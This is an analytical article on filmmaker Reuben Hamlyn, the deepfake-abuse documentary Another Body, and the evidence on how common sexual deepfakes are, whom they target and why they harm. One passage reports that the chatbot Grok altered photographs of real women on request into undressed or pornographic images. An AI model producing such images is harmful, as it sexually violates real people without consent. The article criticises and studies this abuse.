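# Reuben Hamlyn's interviews, talks and writing on deepfake abuse and generative AI

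## Who Reuben Hamlyn is, and where he has spoken

Reuben Hamlyn is a film director, writer and editor from London who works in New York. He is best known for *Another Body* (2023), a documentary he directed with Sophie Compton, a British theatre and film director. The film is about an American engineering student who discovers pornographic deepfake videos of herself. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings that someone makes or alters with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. While promoting the film, Hamlyn gave interviews and talks on deepfake abuse, which means making or sharing sexual deepfakes of a person without their consent. In the interviews, these deepfakes are often called "deepfake porn".

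Hamlyn came to the subject as a filmmaker already interested in technology and male subcultures. The International Documentary Association, which helped fund *Another Body*, describes two of his earlier works on its page for the film. *BROTHER!* is an experimental documentary about masculinity in pro-wrestling subcultures, and *Roger* (2019) is a short drama about a worker for a service app who tries to get past the technology and form a relationship with a client. The British Film Institute and BBC Arts commissioned *Roger* to open a season about growing up online, BBC Four broadcast it, and it won prizes at two festivals.

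Since *Another Body*, Hamlyn has worked in fiction and as an editor. *Reuben Hamlyn*, a profile on the site of the Italian film development programme TorinoFilmLab, credits him as editor of films that premiered at Venice and San Sebastián in 2024 and lists his studies on New York University's graduate film programme. His own latest short is *Bitter Weeds* (2024). NYU Tisch's *Bitter Weeds* describes it as the story of a 16-year-old looking after a grandmother with dementia, who keeps mistaking him for her unfaithful late husband. The film, which is unrelated to deepfakes, reached the shortlist for the student Academy Award.

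### *Another Body*

The film premiered on 11 March 2023 at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas, where the jury gave it a special award for innovation in storytelling. It opened in American cinemas on 20 October and in British ones on 24 November. It later received two British Independent Film Award nominations and, according to the sales agent Cinephil's page *Another Body*, a News and Documentary Emmy nomination for direction. It made only about $24,000 at the box office, so most people who know the film must have come across it on television (the BBC scheduled it for February 2024), through streaming or in the press. Compton said in GirlTalkHQ's *A Dive Into The Danger Of Deepfakes, In New Documentary 'Another Body'* that many streaming services were not backing independent documentaries, and that the team had to build the distribution themselves.

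The project began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Compton told GirlTalkHQ that Hamlyn was researching the alt-right there when he came across the abuse and asked her to help tell the story. She told Smith (2023), in *Another Body*, an interview for the magazine Dazed, that the pair then spent about three months on the board. They wanted a survivor's perspective. Hamlyn told Eye For Film that, on a specialist's suggestion, they took single frames from the videos and ran them through an image search. One frame led to pages on Pornhub and XVideos that gave a young woman's full name, hometown and school. Publishing such details so that strangers can find someone is called doxxing, and here it also let the filmmakers find the woman, whom the film calls Taylor.

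Before writing to Taylor, they asked other survivors and a lawyer how to go about it. Compton recalled worrying that they might be the first to tell her. Their message listed sources of psychological and legal help before it mentioned the film. Taylor had already known for a week or two, because a college friend had sent her the link on Facebook. Gizmodo's *Victims of Deepfakes Are Fighting Back* describes how she first wondered whether someone had hacked the friend's account, then opened the link. Someone had used pictures of her face from her social media accounts in six videos and posted the videos under a profile that impersonated her. She agreed to take part in the film on the understanding that it would hide her identity.

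Taylor later learned that a fellow student, "Julia", was also a target. Julia's boyfriend posted about deepfakes in their friends' group chat, and Taylor at first feared that he meant hers. According to Hamlyn, Taylor and Julia were the only women among 50 students on their engineering programme. Together they searched 4chan and similar sites and concluded that the likely maker was "Mike", a former friend from the course. According to Smith, they inferred that he made the videos in revenge because both women had stopped acting as his stand-in therapists. Their search also turned up deepfakes of Gibi, a YouTuber who makes ASMR videos (soft, relaxing sounds), and she became the third main voice in the film.

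"Mike" is a pseudonym for the man the women and the filmmakers identified as the perpetrator. In *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI*, an interview for the Canadian magazine POV, Compton told Mullen that she was confident he was responsible and that Gibi was pursuing a legal case against him on the same evidence. None of the 2023 interviews reports a charge or a judgment, and the public evidence supports calling him only the "likely maker".

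Hamlyn said in the same interview that the directors had already seen the deepfakes of Julia, contacted her separately, noticed that she attended Taylor's university and suspected a connection. They interviewed both women but did not introduce them, because they did not know whether the two were friends, and waited until each came across the other's story. Taylor makes the discovery on screen herself, but the directors had suspected it first. There is a decent case for their silence, because telling Taylor would have exposed Julia's situation to a classmate, but it also left both women alone for a while with a problem they shared.

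The film is evidence from one well-documented but unusual case. In *SXSW 2023* (Martin, 2023), an interview for the magazine Cinema Femme, Compton said that the filmmakers altered only identifying details and that most of the messages on screen are the originals rewritten with new names. But she told Mullen that the vast majority of targets never identify the perpetrator. Taylor and Julia identified Mike because he had worked on such a scale that he left a trail. Hamlyn mentioned a scene, cut from the final edit, in which the police assign Taylor a detective, which happened only because her father's friend had a cousin in the state police.

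Much of the footage is a video diary that Taylor filmed herself. Hamlyn told Eye For Film that this was partly for her mental health, since she could decide when to talk and had no crew in her home. The format also suited a story about pictures scraped from social media, and it let production continue through the pandemic. The directors had expected to make a 30-minute short, but the women's detective work turned it into an 80-minute feature.

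### What a face swap does

Compton told GirlTalkHQ that a deepfake is a video or image doctored so that one person's face replaces another's. That describes a face swap, the type of deepfake in Taylor's case. The word "deepfake" now also covers cloned voices and pictures that a program generates from scratch.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body in footage. The body and setting come from that footage. A machine-learning model learns the new face from pictures, then renders it in each frame with the pose and expression of the person who was filmed.

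The abusive videos put Taylor's face, without her knowledge, on footage of a porn performer. The documentary uses the same technique to keep Taylor and Julia anonymous, covering their faces with those of consenting actors, which the filmmakers call "face veils". The audience learns of the disguise only partway through. Hamlyn told Smith that when Taylor smiles in the film "that's the original Taylor smiling". Viewers can't check this because the original footage is private, but it follows from how face swaps work. The producer, Elizabeth Woodward, told Martin that the artist Fernando Sánchez Liste collaborated on the deepfakes and that a casting agency looked for actors who were also activists of some kind.

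### My Image My Choice

Compton, Hamlyn and Woodward ran the campaign My Image My Choice alongside the film. It opposes image-based sexual abuse, which includes making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether real or fabricated. The campaign began by publishing survivors' accounts, and Woodward said it had passed testimony to the UK Law Commission, the World Economic Forum and a White House task force. Kent, who wrote about the campaign for the magazine Service95, reported that it held an online summit in March 2024 that brought survivors together with officials and technology companies.

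Its best-known petition called for the closure of MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake website. The petition had more than 50,000 signatures by March 2023, and Compton later said the campaign's petitions had more than 100,000 in total. The site has since gone offline, but 404 Media, in promoting a podcast series about the hunt for the person behind it, describes a "post-Mr. Deepfakes world" that is still far from free of AI abuse.

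The campaign's effect on government is harder to judge, and Compton's own accounts of it differ in tone. She told GirlTalkHQ that testimony from Taylor and Gibi had been pivotal in getting deepfake porn included in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She told Mullen that the order did not seem to have changed much for survivors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

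Compton described the campaign to Mullen as the core of the film's marketing. When Hamlyn talks about deepfakes, he is nearly always promoting both a film and a cause. That does not make him wrong, but the numbers he quotes need checking against sources with less at stake.

### Interviews, talks and writing

Hamlyn gives his own views most fully in the Eye For Film interview of March 2023, which he did alone just after SXSW. Martin's interview, published on 24 March, is a three-way conversation with Compton and Woodward. In it, Hamlyn mainly describes finding Taylor and warns that online misogyny does not stay online.

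Hamlyn gave two more joint interviews with Compton in the autumn. Smith's appeared on 2 November 2023, and Mullen's took place over Zoom shortly before the film opened in Toronto on 10 November. Compton does much of the talking in these interviews, but the two directors make different points. Hamlyn answers Smith's question about whether the technology is inherently bad. When Smith asks whether misogyny is the root cause, Compton agrees "100 per cent", while Hamlyn talks about anonymity and how harmless 4chan threads can lead young users towards extreme ones.

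Hamlyn also spoke to fellow documentary makers. The International Documentary Association (2023) streamed the film with a recorded Q&A with both directors, available until 10 October, then hosted them on a panel about using deepfakes to hide the identity of sources. *Ethics, Anonymity & Deep Fakes* (International Documentary Association, 2023), dated 19 October, lists the other speakers as the filmmaker Violeta Ayala and Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a lawyer with the human rights group Witness, with Joshua Glick as moderator. A write-up by the broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify quotes some of Hamlyn's broadest remarks on generative AI. He worried that synthetic media "are dissolving trust in imagery", the foundation of documentary. He thought filmmakers who use the tools have a duty to teach audiences about them, but admitted that explaining the trick can break a film's emotional flow. *Reuben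 Hamlyn*, a speaker page from the Australian International Documentary Conference (AIDC), lists him as an online participant sometime after the SXSW premiere.

The remaining talks on record are two podcasts. In Capital G Media (2024), the host Marta Djordjevic talks to Hamlyn alone about making the film and how people can protect themselves. In *Blurred Boundaries*, episode 279 of the American interview show Meredith for Real, both directors discuss who the perpetrators are, what motivates them and how the abuse could be legal. The episode is undated, but its notes link to the campaign to block MrDeepFakes, so it probably came out before the site disappeared.

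The talk programme What She Said published an interview by Brodie in which all the answers are Compton's, though the introduction mentions a conversation with Hamlyn a week earlier. Gizmodo's feature quotes Gibi and the lawyer Adam Dodge, who advised Taylor, but not Hamlyn. Wired (2023) and The Sydney Morning Herald (February 2024) also ran features on the film.

Hamlyn's writing is mostly for the screen. He wrote *Another Body* with Compton and the editor Isabel Freeman, and *Bitter Weeds* alone. The International Documentary Association, which publishes Documentary Magazine, has a contributor page titled *Reuben Hamlyn*. The page has the labels "Feature" and "Online Feature" under its heading for articles but gives no titles, so it does not establish that he wrote either piece. He does not appear to have written a newspaper op-ed, and he seems to have made no public statement on deepfakes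 in 2025 or 2026, when image generators became far more capable than the face-swapping tools he had described.

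## How large the problem is, and whom it targets

In March 2023 Hamlyn told Eye For Film that 90% of deepfakes online are non-consensual porn of women. In November he told Smith that 96% are non-consensual pornography, without specifying women. Neither interview gives a source, but both figures closely match counts by one company, Deeptrace of Amsterdam, later renamed Sensity. Deeptrace sold deepfake detection, so it stood to gain if people thought deepfakes were a large and growing threat.

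### Where the 90% and the 96% come from

The 96% figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, which Ajder, Patrini and colleagues published for Deeptrace in 2019. They found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July of that year. Websites dedicated to pornographic deepfakes held 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites held another 802, together 95.8% of the total.

The team found the dedicated sites through Google and links on deepfake forums. They searched mainstream pornography sites for "deepfake", and on YouTube they looked at channels that mainly publish deepfakes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, they largely skipped the dark web and rarely looked beyond the English-speaking internet.

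So the 96% is mostly a share of the deepfakes that people openly presented as deepfakes. A count like this would probably miss the videos of Taylor, the student in *Another Body*, because whoever posted them used a profile that impersonated her. The team also treated all the pornography as non-consensual without measuring consent, which is a fair assumption given that nearly all the faces they identified belonged to well-known actresses and singers.

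Hamlyn's 90% figure probably comes from Sensity's later data. According to the New Zealand Classification Office's *AI-powered tools and the creation of deepfakes*, Sensity found roughly 85,000 deepfake videos online at the end of 2020. Between 90 and 95% were non-consensual pornography, and about 90% of that pornography showed women.

Hamlyn's sentence wrongly combines those two percentages. In the 2020 figures, 90 to 95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and 90% of those show women, so he should have said that 81 to 86% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography of women. Using the 2019 figures, he could have said 96%, because every pornographic video the team analysed showed a woman. His 90% falls between the two, and the error barely affects his point.

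The age of the figures is a bigger problem. In November 2023 Hamlyn gave the 96% in the present tense, though it was four years old. Henry Ajder, the lead author of the 2019 count, had already told Angler (2021), in *Henry Ajder*, that tools for harmless face swaps had "really exploded". His estimate was now 90 to 95% of *malicious* uses of synthetic media, which is a much narrower claim than 96% of all deepfakes.

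A more recent count supports Hamlyn, although it also comes from a vendor. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, a February 2026 check of claims by Northern Irish politicians, cites the cybersecurity firm Security Hero, which counted 95,820 deepfake videos for 2023. Of these, 98% were pornographic, and 99% of the people in the pornography were women. But Security Hero searched in much the same way as Deeptrace had, so neither count would include a face swap that someone made on a phone and sent to a few friends.

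### How many deepfakes, and how many people

Even an exact figure for the pornographic share of deepfakes cannot be used to work out how many deepfakes exist or how many people they depict. If a million people made non-pornographic face swaps tomorrow, the share would fall sharply, but there would be just as many victims. The number of videos is also a poor guide to the number of targets, because one person can appear in many videos. In the 2019 count, each of the ten most-targeted women appeared in more than 100.

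The available totals all come from companies. The Hindu reported the one for June 2020.

| Date | Deepfake videos found | Pornographic share | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 7,964 | not given | Deeptrace |
| July 2019 | 14,678 | 96% | Deeptrace |
| June 2020 | 49,081 | not given | Deeptrace |
| End of 2020 | about 85,000 | 90–95% | Sensity |
| 2023 | 95,820 | 98% | Security Hero |

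On these numbers, growth almost stopped after 2020, which is hard to believe. The Learning Network, a Canadian project on gender-based violence, cites an estimate of 720,000 sexual deepfakes by summer 2022. That is roughly what 85,000 becomes if it doubles every six months, and more than seven times Security Hero's later count. The estimate extends an old trend and the count probably missed many deepfakes, so neither is very reliable. Compton's statement to the news site Context that deepfake porn was "no longer niche" is better supported than any total.

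The table also leaves out still images. In 2020 Sensity investigated a bot on the messaging app Telegram that made fake nudes from a single photograph. The Classification Office reports that people had by then publicly shared the bot's pictures of around 104,852 women, some of whom appeared to be under age. The number of women is larger than the number of deepfake videos Sensity counted on the whole internet.

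### What people report about themselves

Measuring what share of the population has been a target requires a survey, because counting files cannot show it. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. The survey covered at least 1,600 people in each of ten countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Umbach works at Google, which Hamlyn accuses of sending people to deepfake sites.

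In the weighted results, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a pornographic deepfake video of them (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.6%). The rate was highest in Australia, at 3.7%, followed by South Korea at 3.1% and Mexico at 2.9%. Of all respondents, 1.8% admitted to doing at least one of these things to somebody else. Viewing was more common, with 6.2% saying they had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% saying they had watched deepfake pornography of ordinary people.

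The 2.2% figure is probably too low. The researchers asked only about experiences since age 18, and their follow-up questions about deepfakes covered only videos, so a fabricated still nude would not count. People also can't report abuse they don't know about, and Taylor found out about hers because a friend sent her a link.

Men reported more victimisation than women, which is awkward for Hamlyn. Among men, 1.6% said that someone had made a deepfake of them, compared with 0.7% of women. The figures were 1.6% and 0.8% for threats, and 1.5% and 1.0% for sharing, though the gap for sharing is small enough to be chance.

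Umbach and colleagues point to sexual extortion as a possible reason this differs from video counts, in which almost every target is a woman. In sexual extortion, someone threatens to send a video to the target's family or friends unless the target pays. The extortionist doesn't need to publish the video, so it may never reach a site where anyone could count it, and some earlier research found that men face such threats more often than heterosexual women do. The threats are common. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reports that 14.5% of the same 16,693 people had experienced at least one threat to share intimate images of them.

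The researchers also note that the public videos mostly show actresses and musicians, who may be less likely to answer surveys. The gap could also widen because a woman whose face is on an obscure forum may never find out, while a man threatened with extortion hears about the video from the person who has it.

All this is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not ask why anyone had made the deepfakes. Mistaken or joking answers could also explain the difference. The rates are so low that the comparison rests on roughly 130 men and 60 women who said that someone had made a deepfake of them. If one man in a hundred misread the question or answered it as a joke, the difference would disappear. YouGov's quality checks catch bots and people who rush, but they would not reliably catch such answers.

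Hamlyn's claim still holds because it was about deepfakes *online*, and nearly all of the ones researchers can find there are of women. The survey is better evidence against the 2019 report's broader conclusion that deepfake pornography "exclusively targets and harms women".

### Are political deepfakes a distraction?

Hamlyn used his 90% figure to argue that news coverage of deepfakes focused on the wrong dangers. He told Eye For Film that it mostly dealt with threats to democracy and geopolitics. He called these fears "very overblown" and said they were "completely eclipsing" what was already happening to women. One such fear was of a deepfake of Vladimir Putin setting off a nuclear war, though he conceded that this might happen.

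He is clearly right about volume. Only 622 of the 14,678 videos in the 2019 count were not pornographic. Politicians made up 12% of the people in the non-pornographic deepfakes on the leading YouTube channels. If that share held for all 622, about 75 videos showed politicians, or about 0.5% of the total.

That 12% covered politicians of both sexes in videos that were not pornographic, and 61% of the people in those videos were men. People still misquote the 12%. The first International AI Safety Report, in a passage that FactCheckNI reproduces, gives it as the share of deepfake abuse on YouTube that targets *female* politicians.

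Newer evidence is consistent with the earlier findings. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the 100 most downloaded models for generating pictures of real people on Civitai, a site where users share AI image models. They found models of actors, musicians, porn performers and internet personalities, but none of politicians.

But the number of deepfakes is a poor guide to political danger. A single well-timed clip could do serious damage, and somebody who wants to fool voters will not put "deepfake" in the title, so a count based on searching for that word will probably miss it. Phone fraud is even harder to count, because a call leaves nothing on a website. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to criminals after a phone call in what sounded like the voice of the parent company's chief executive. The firm's insurer blamed a cloned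 voice, although nobody released a recording that could prove it. Hamlyn's contrast between politics and pornography does not cover this kind of fraud.

The early political cases partly support him. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2019 that crude edits caused more trouble in politics than deepfakes did. The best-known example was a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had slowed down to make her sound drunk. It got more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page.

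Gabon's government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months. He looked odd, and opponents declared the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance as proof that something was wrong. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government later said that Bongo had had a stroke. The episode fits Hamlyn's scepticism, since it took no fake to cause trouble. But the idea of deepfakes had made a real video easier to disbelieve, a political harm that counting fakes doesn't measure.

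These cases come from a period when deepfakes were slow and difficult to make. The tools have since become cheaper for propagandists and fraudsters as well as for pornographers, so "overblown" is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in March 2023. His percentage shows what most deepfakes are but doesn't measure how much harm the rest could do, so it never supported the "overblown" half of the argument.

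The complaint about too little attention is also out of date, in this case because attention has grown. In January 2026, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted the 96% and 98% figures in a debate on violence against women and girls. Around the same time, a scandal over sexual images made with a chatbot prompted official investigations in several countries.

### Cheaper tools

The chatbot was Grok, which is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users found that it would alter photographs of real women on request to show them undressed or in pornographic scenes. Hundreds of these pictures spread across X within days. Users needed only a photograph and a typed instruction to make one.

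Making a deepfake was much harder in 2019. IEEE Spectrum described the free face-swapping code as difficult for an average person to use. People without the skill could pay a service to do it. Ajder and colleagues found one that needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing. Prices for such services started at $2.99 a video.

DeepNude, the first well-known shortcut for making fake nudes, went on sale in June 2019. It was a nudify app, a tool that turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. It took 30 seconds per picture and worked only on women, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. A critical article brought so many visitors that the site went down within a day. The makers withdrew the app, but other people soon shared copies, and two new services offered what they called an improved version from $1 a photo. From July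 2019, people were also publicly sharing fake nudes made with the Telegram bot.

Image generators then made it possible to create a whole scene from a written description, without starting from an existing picture or video. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Faces of the future* explains that the newer models can reproduce a person's likeness, whereas older tools altered existing pictures. A general-purpose generator can't reproduce a private individual's likeness on its own, but a user can train it a little further on photographs of that person. This produces a small add-on file that the user can share.

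Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 of these files tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders said they had needed as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is high-end consumer equipment. That is far less than the 250 photographs and two days that the 2019 service needed. The comparison is a little unfair because the old service delivered a video and these models make still images. But the old customer got only one video for the money, while a trained model can keep producing pictures indefinitely.

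The figure of nearly 35,000 is a count of models that depict real people, many of which may never have produced a sexual image. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Those tags surely understate the sexual use, because Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people and uploaders who admit to that purpose risk losing the model. Still, the researchers could not see what people did with the models after downloading them, and for ethical reasons they generated no images themselves.

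The evidence on gender is stronger. Hawkins and colleagues checked a separate set of 15,349 models by hand, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The match with the 96% from 2019 is a coincidence, because that figure was the share of deepfakes that were pornographic. Still, these academics had no detection software to sell and studied tools instead of videos, and they found the same lopsided pattern as the vendors.

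Most, but not all, of the models were of celebrities. More than 1,000 had tags that linked their subjects to Instagram, and at least one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Ajder had told Angler in 2021 that easier tools were moving the abuse from celebrities to private individuals, and the trend has reached schools. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Hearing about a deepfake is very different from being its target, but neither the video counts nor the ten-country survey of adults would capture much of this abuse.

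### Can anyone still tell?

Over 2023, Hamlyn spoke more firmly about how hard deepfakes are to detect. In March he said that he and Compton could tell the videos of Taylor were fake because they had spent so long looking at deepfakes, but that an untrained viewer could easily take them for real. He doubted he could still spot a well-made one. In November he told Mullen that a deepfake made to look real is "almost impossible to detect".

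Research on the unaided eye comes close to supporting that claim. Umbach and colleagues list studies in which people could not reliably identify fake audio, photographs and video. Detection software copes badly with unfamiliar kinds of fake and with poor lighting or cheap cameras, and one study found that it performed worse on deepfakes of women than on those of men. Real intimate images are often taken with bad cameras in bad light, so a fake in the same style is about the hardest case for a detector. "Almost impossible" still goes further than these studies, which show only that people and software make many mistakes. But the generators have improved since he said it, and the Oxford Internet Institute describes their output as harder to detect than ever.

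How much a detector helps depends on where a deepfake appears. In the 2019 count, 94% of the pornographic videos were on dedicated sites. These sites dealt almost entirely in fakes, so their visitors already knew what they were watching and would have learned nothing new from even a perfect detector. A detector could have helped Taylor, because the deepfakes of her appeared under her own name on ordinary pornography sites, where Hamlyn recalled that only one commenter suspected a deepfake.

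## Why a fabricated image harms a real person

Compton told Martin that people play down deepfake abuse by saying it isn't even the woman's face or body. The objection has some force, because nobody filmed Taylor and she wasn't involved in the sex in the videos. Hamlyn gave his fullest answer when his Eye For Film interviewer suggested that deepfakes were not so different from the old harassment of scrawling someone's phone number on a toilet wall with an invitation to call for sex.

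Hamlyn makes two separate claims in his answer. The first is that viewers may believe the video is real and act on that belief, especially when it carries the woman's name and college. The second is that seeing yourself in a sex scene you never agreed to is a violation that injures you even if the video fools nobody. Hamlyn moves from one to the other without distinguishing them, but they call for different remedies, because a clear enough label could prevent the first harm but not the second.

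### Belief

According to Hamlyn, the strangers who contacted Taylor assumed she was publishing pornography and soliciting. When the interviewer asked whether viewers thought such videos were real, he said people "will believe what they want to believe". Gibi, the YouTuber in the film, told Gizmodo that people she knew had believed crude early fakes of her were real, and that a friend had lost advertisers who thought the friend was making pornography.

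In *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues report similar stories from interviews with 15 Australian victims. Someone had opened an account in one woman's name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and filled it with deepfakes. One of her managers followed the page. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". Another woman dreaded employers' background checks.

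The researchers argue that victims of deepfakes, unlike victims of real leaked images, have the added burden of proving that the picture is false. One woman's ex-partner sent her the fakes, insisted that they showed her, and said nobody else would know either way. She knew they didn't show her, but she could not see how to convince the police.

### Violation

Hamlyn called a sexual deepfake "a kind of reproduction of sexual violence". One woman in the Australian interviews said she felt violated, exposed and betrayed by "something of me that wasn't me". The lawyer Adam Dodge told Gizmodo that deepfakes cause lasting trauma even when everyone knows they are fake.

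Hamlyn's wording is open to an objection, though. Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that traditional objections about the sexual abuse of the people depicted do not apply to deepfakes. No assault on Taylor took place that a video could reproduce. The claim is stronger if it rests on consent, because someone took her likeness and decided for her how she would appear sexually.

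In *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, Räsänen (2026) argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. But an act that is harmless when someone chooses it can be a grave wrong when someone else imposes it, and sex is the most familiar example. Even if Räsänen is right, it would follow only that other deepfakes might be just as bad, not that sexual deepfakes are harmless.

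The interviews show that both harms occur, but 15 volunteers from a research panel can't show how often. Surveys help a little. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites research by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised deepfake nudes as harmful to the person depicted, but this measures opinion rather than harm itself. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational survey that also covers real images, found that annoyance and anger were the most common reactions. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. Some respondents reported no effect at all, even though the questionnaire didn't offer that answer. Serious harm is therefore common enough to worry about, but not every victim experiences it.

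### Four hard cases

Writing a woman's phone number on a toilet wall can harm her if readers believe what it says about her, or just think the number is worth a try. Hamlyn accepted that deepfake abuse overlaps with this, and compared Taylor's doxxing to a number on a truck-stop wall. He thought graffiti lacked the violation of a deepfake, because it shows only what its author imagined and the woman doesn't see herself in a sex scene. That is mostly right, although a woman who finds her number there may well feel that someone has used her sexually.

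Hamlyn noted that people have been able to fake photographs for about 20 years and have learned to distrust them, while they still tend to trust video. Fewer viewers should therefore believe an old Photoshopped image than a deepfake video, but the image also violates the woman because it puts her in the same kind of scene. Hamlyn's contrast between photographs and video was reasonable in March 2023 but is quickly becoming outdated. As viewers learn to distrust video as well, the case against deepfakes will have to rely more on the violation and less on the risk that people believe them.

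Labelling a deepfake as fake does not undo the violation, and it may not stop the video from influencing viewers. In the experiment reported in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), labels frequently helped people remember which information was real, but the paper also cites research in which videos influenced people who knew they were fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes another experiment, with videos of a public figure, in which warning labels raised the detection rate only from 10.7% to 21.6%. It adds that people often keep their first emotional response after learning that something is fake. Neither experiment used pornography, where viewers may care even less about the label.

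The case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub is better evidence. In 2018 someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, writes that few people believed it, yet it led to a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Mahr concludes that the harm lay in violation and public shaming, not in deception.

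Rape threats come from an audience, so they are also different from the injury of seeing oneself in the scene. People can make them without believing the video is real, and Hamlyn's two claims leave out this harm. It is probably the best reply to anyone who thinks a label solves the problem. Mahr still goes too far in treating deception as secondary for sexual deepfakes in general, because a student whose full name appears on Pornhub may have nobody to vouch for her, unlike a well-known journalist, whose colleagues and readers will doubt such a video.

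The hardest case for Hamlyn is a deepfake that its maker never shares. Nobody else can believe it, and the woman can't see herself in a video she doesn't know about. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) offers an answer by treating the creation of the image as an infringement of sexual privacy. It draws on the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, who describe the harm as exploiting a person's sexual identity for someone else's gratification. But a private sexual fantasy arguably does the same, and most people don't think it wrongs anyone. The obvious difference is that a file can leak and cause harm later.

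So neither ground clearly applies while the secret is kept, and if she finds out, the violation returns. Such cases may also be rarer than philosophers' interest in them suggests, since all ten perpetrators in the Australian interviews had shared what they made.

### The makers

Hamlyn learned about the people who make and request these videos by researching 4chan. He told Smith that they post anonymously, assume there will be no consequences and, if they are doing something criminal, mostly use a VPN to hide where they are connecting from. "The mask really comes off," he said, and they write things that could get them fired. He thought the men already held the beliefs they expressed, so anonymity had not created them, but taking part in the forum reinforced them.

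Hamlyn also described "a bit of cognitive dissonance" among posters. They discussed a video with no sense that it might hurt the woman in it, yet they used such videos to humiliate people, which only works if the videos hurt them.

In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) used the same Australian interviews to ask perpetrators about their reasons. As far as they knew, it was the first peer-reviewed study to interview both perpetrators and victims. In June 2024 a recruitment company invited people from its research database, and the team interviewed the 15 victims along with eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53, who had made sexual deepfakes. The audio-only Zoom interviews lasted 48 minutes on average, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

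They found four motives:

| Motive | Who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Victims only | Strangers threatened to send deepfakes to a victim's Facebook friends |
| Curiosity | Perpetrators only | One felt a "God like buzz" at being able to make the image |
| Causing harm | Both | A man sent deepfakes of a former partner to workplace chat groups |
| Approval from peers | Both | Friends admired the skill that went into an image |

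The study strongly supports what Hamlyn said about denial. Perpetrators agreed that deepfakes could be harmful and then explained why theirs weren't. One belonged to an online group where up to 20 people edited and shared a woman's OnlyFans pictures. They considered her "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself. This also helps explain the contradiction Hamlyn noticed, since a man can know that deepfakes humiliate people and still find an excuse for his own.

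Anonymity fits these perpetrators less well, because they mostly used direct messages and private chat groups, where many of the recipients knew them. One even printed his images on T-shirts. But they shared a lack of consequences with Hamlyn's posters, since none had faced a legal penalty.

### Does 4chan radicalise its users?

Hamlyn claims that 4chan changes people. He told Smith that some of its threads, such as those for fans of manga and anime, are innocuous and "quite sweet". But he said "kids" come for these threads, someone refers them to the board for sexual requests or the extreme right-wing one, and they begin to imitate what they find there.

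The perpetrator study can't test this because it recruited from a research panel, not from 4chan, and did not follow anyone over time. Its perpetrators were also not kids. Their average age was almost 37, although in Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Flynn speaks of "young men" who encourage one another.

The 2026 paper describes a "digital drift", in which some perpetrators made deepfakes without much planning because the tools were easy to use. Hamlyn was talking about a drift into a set of beliefs rather than an act.

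The claim is plausible but so far unproven, because the only remaining evidence is his own observation. Watching a board for three months can show that users send newcomers to worse places, but not how many newcomers go, or whether those who do were already looking for something similar. To find out, a study would need to follow the same users from their first threads onwards.

### Misogyny, online and off

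Hamlyn told Martin that online misogyny "does not exist in a vacuum", and the engineering programme in the film is his best example. Taylor and Julia, the only two women in a group of 50, felt they had to put up with the sexism around them. He told Eye For Film that they could see this wasn't right only after they had moved away from it. He expected them to meet more sexism in an industry where the boys "might have grown up a little bit". The likely maker of the videos was a former friend from the same course.

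Fabricated images also have consequences offline. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, known for speaking out, whose peers circulated explicit images with her face on them. Under pressure, she resigned from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies.

Compton goes further than Hamlyn and considers misogyny the root cause. She told Smith that reading the forums was like hearing what goes on "inside the locker room", and that the amount of joking and male bonding shocked her. The perpetrator study supports her point about bonding. One man recalled that his friends were "in awe" of an image and that nobody told him not to send it.

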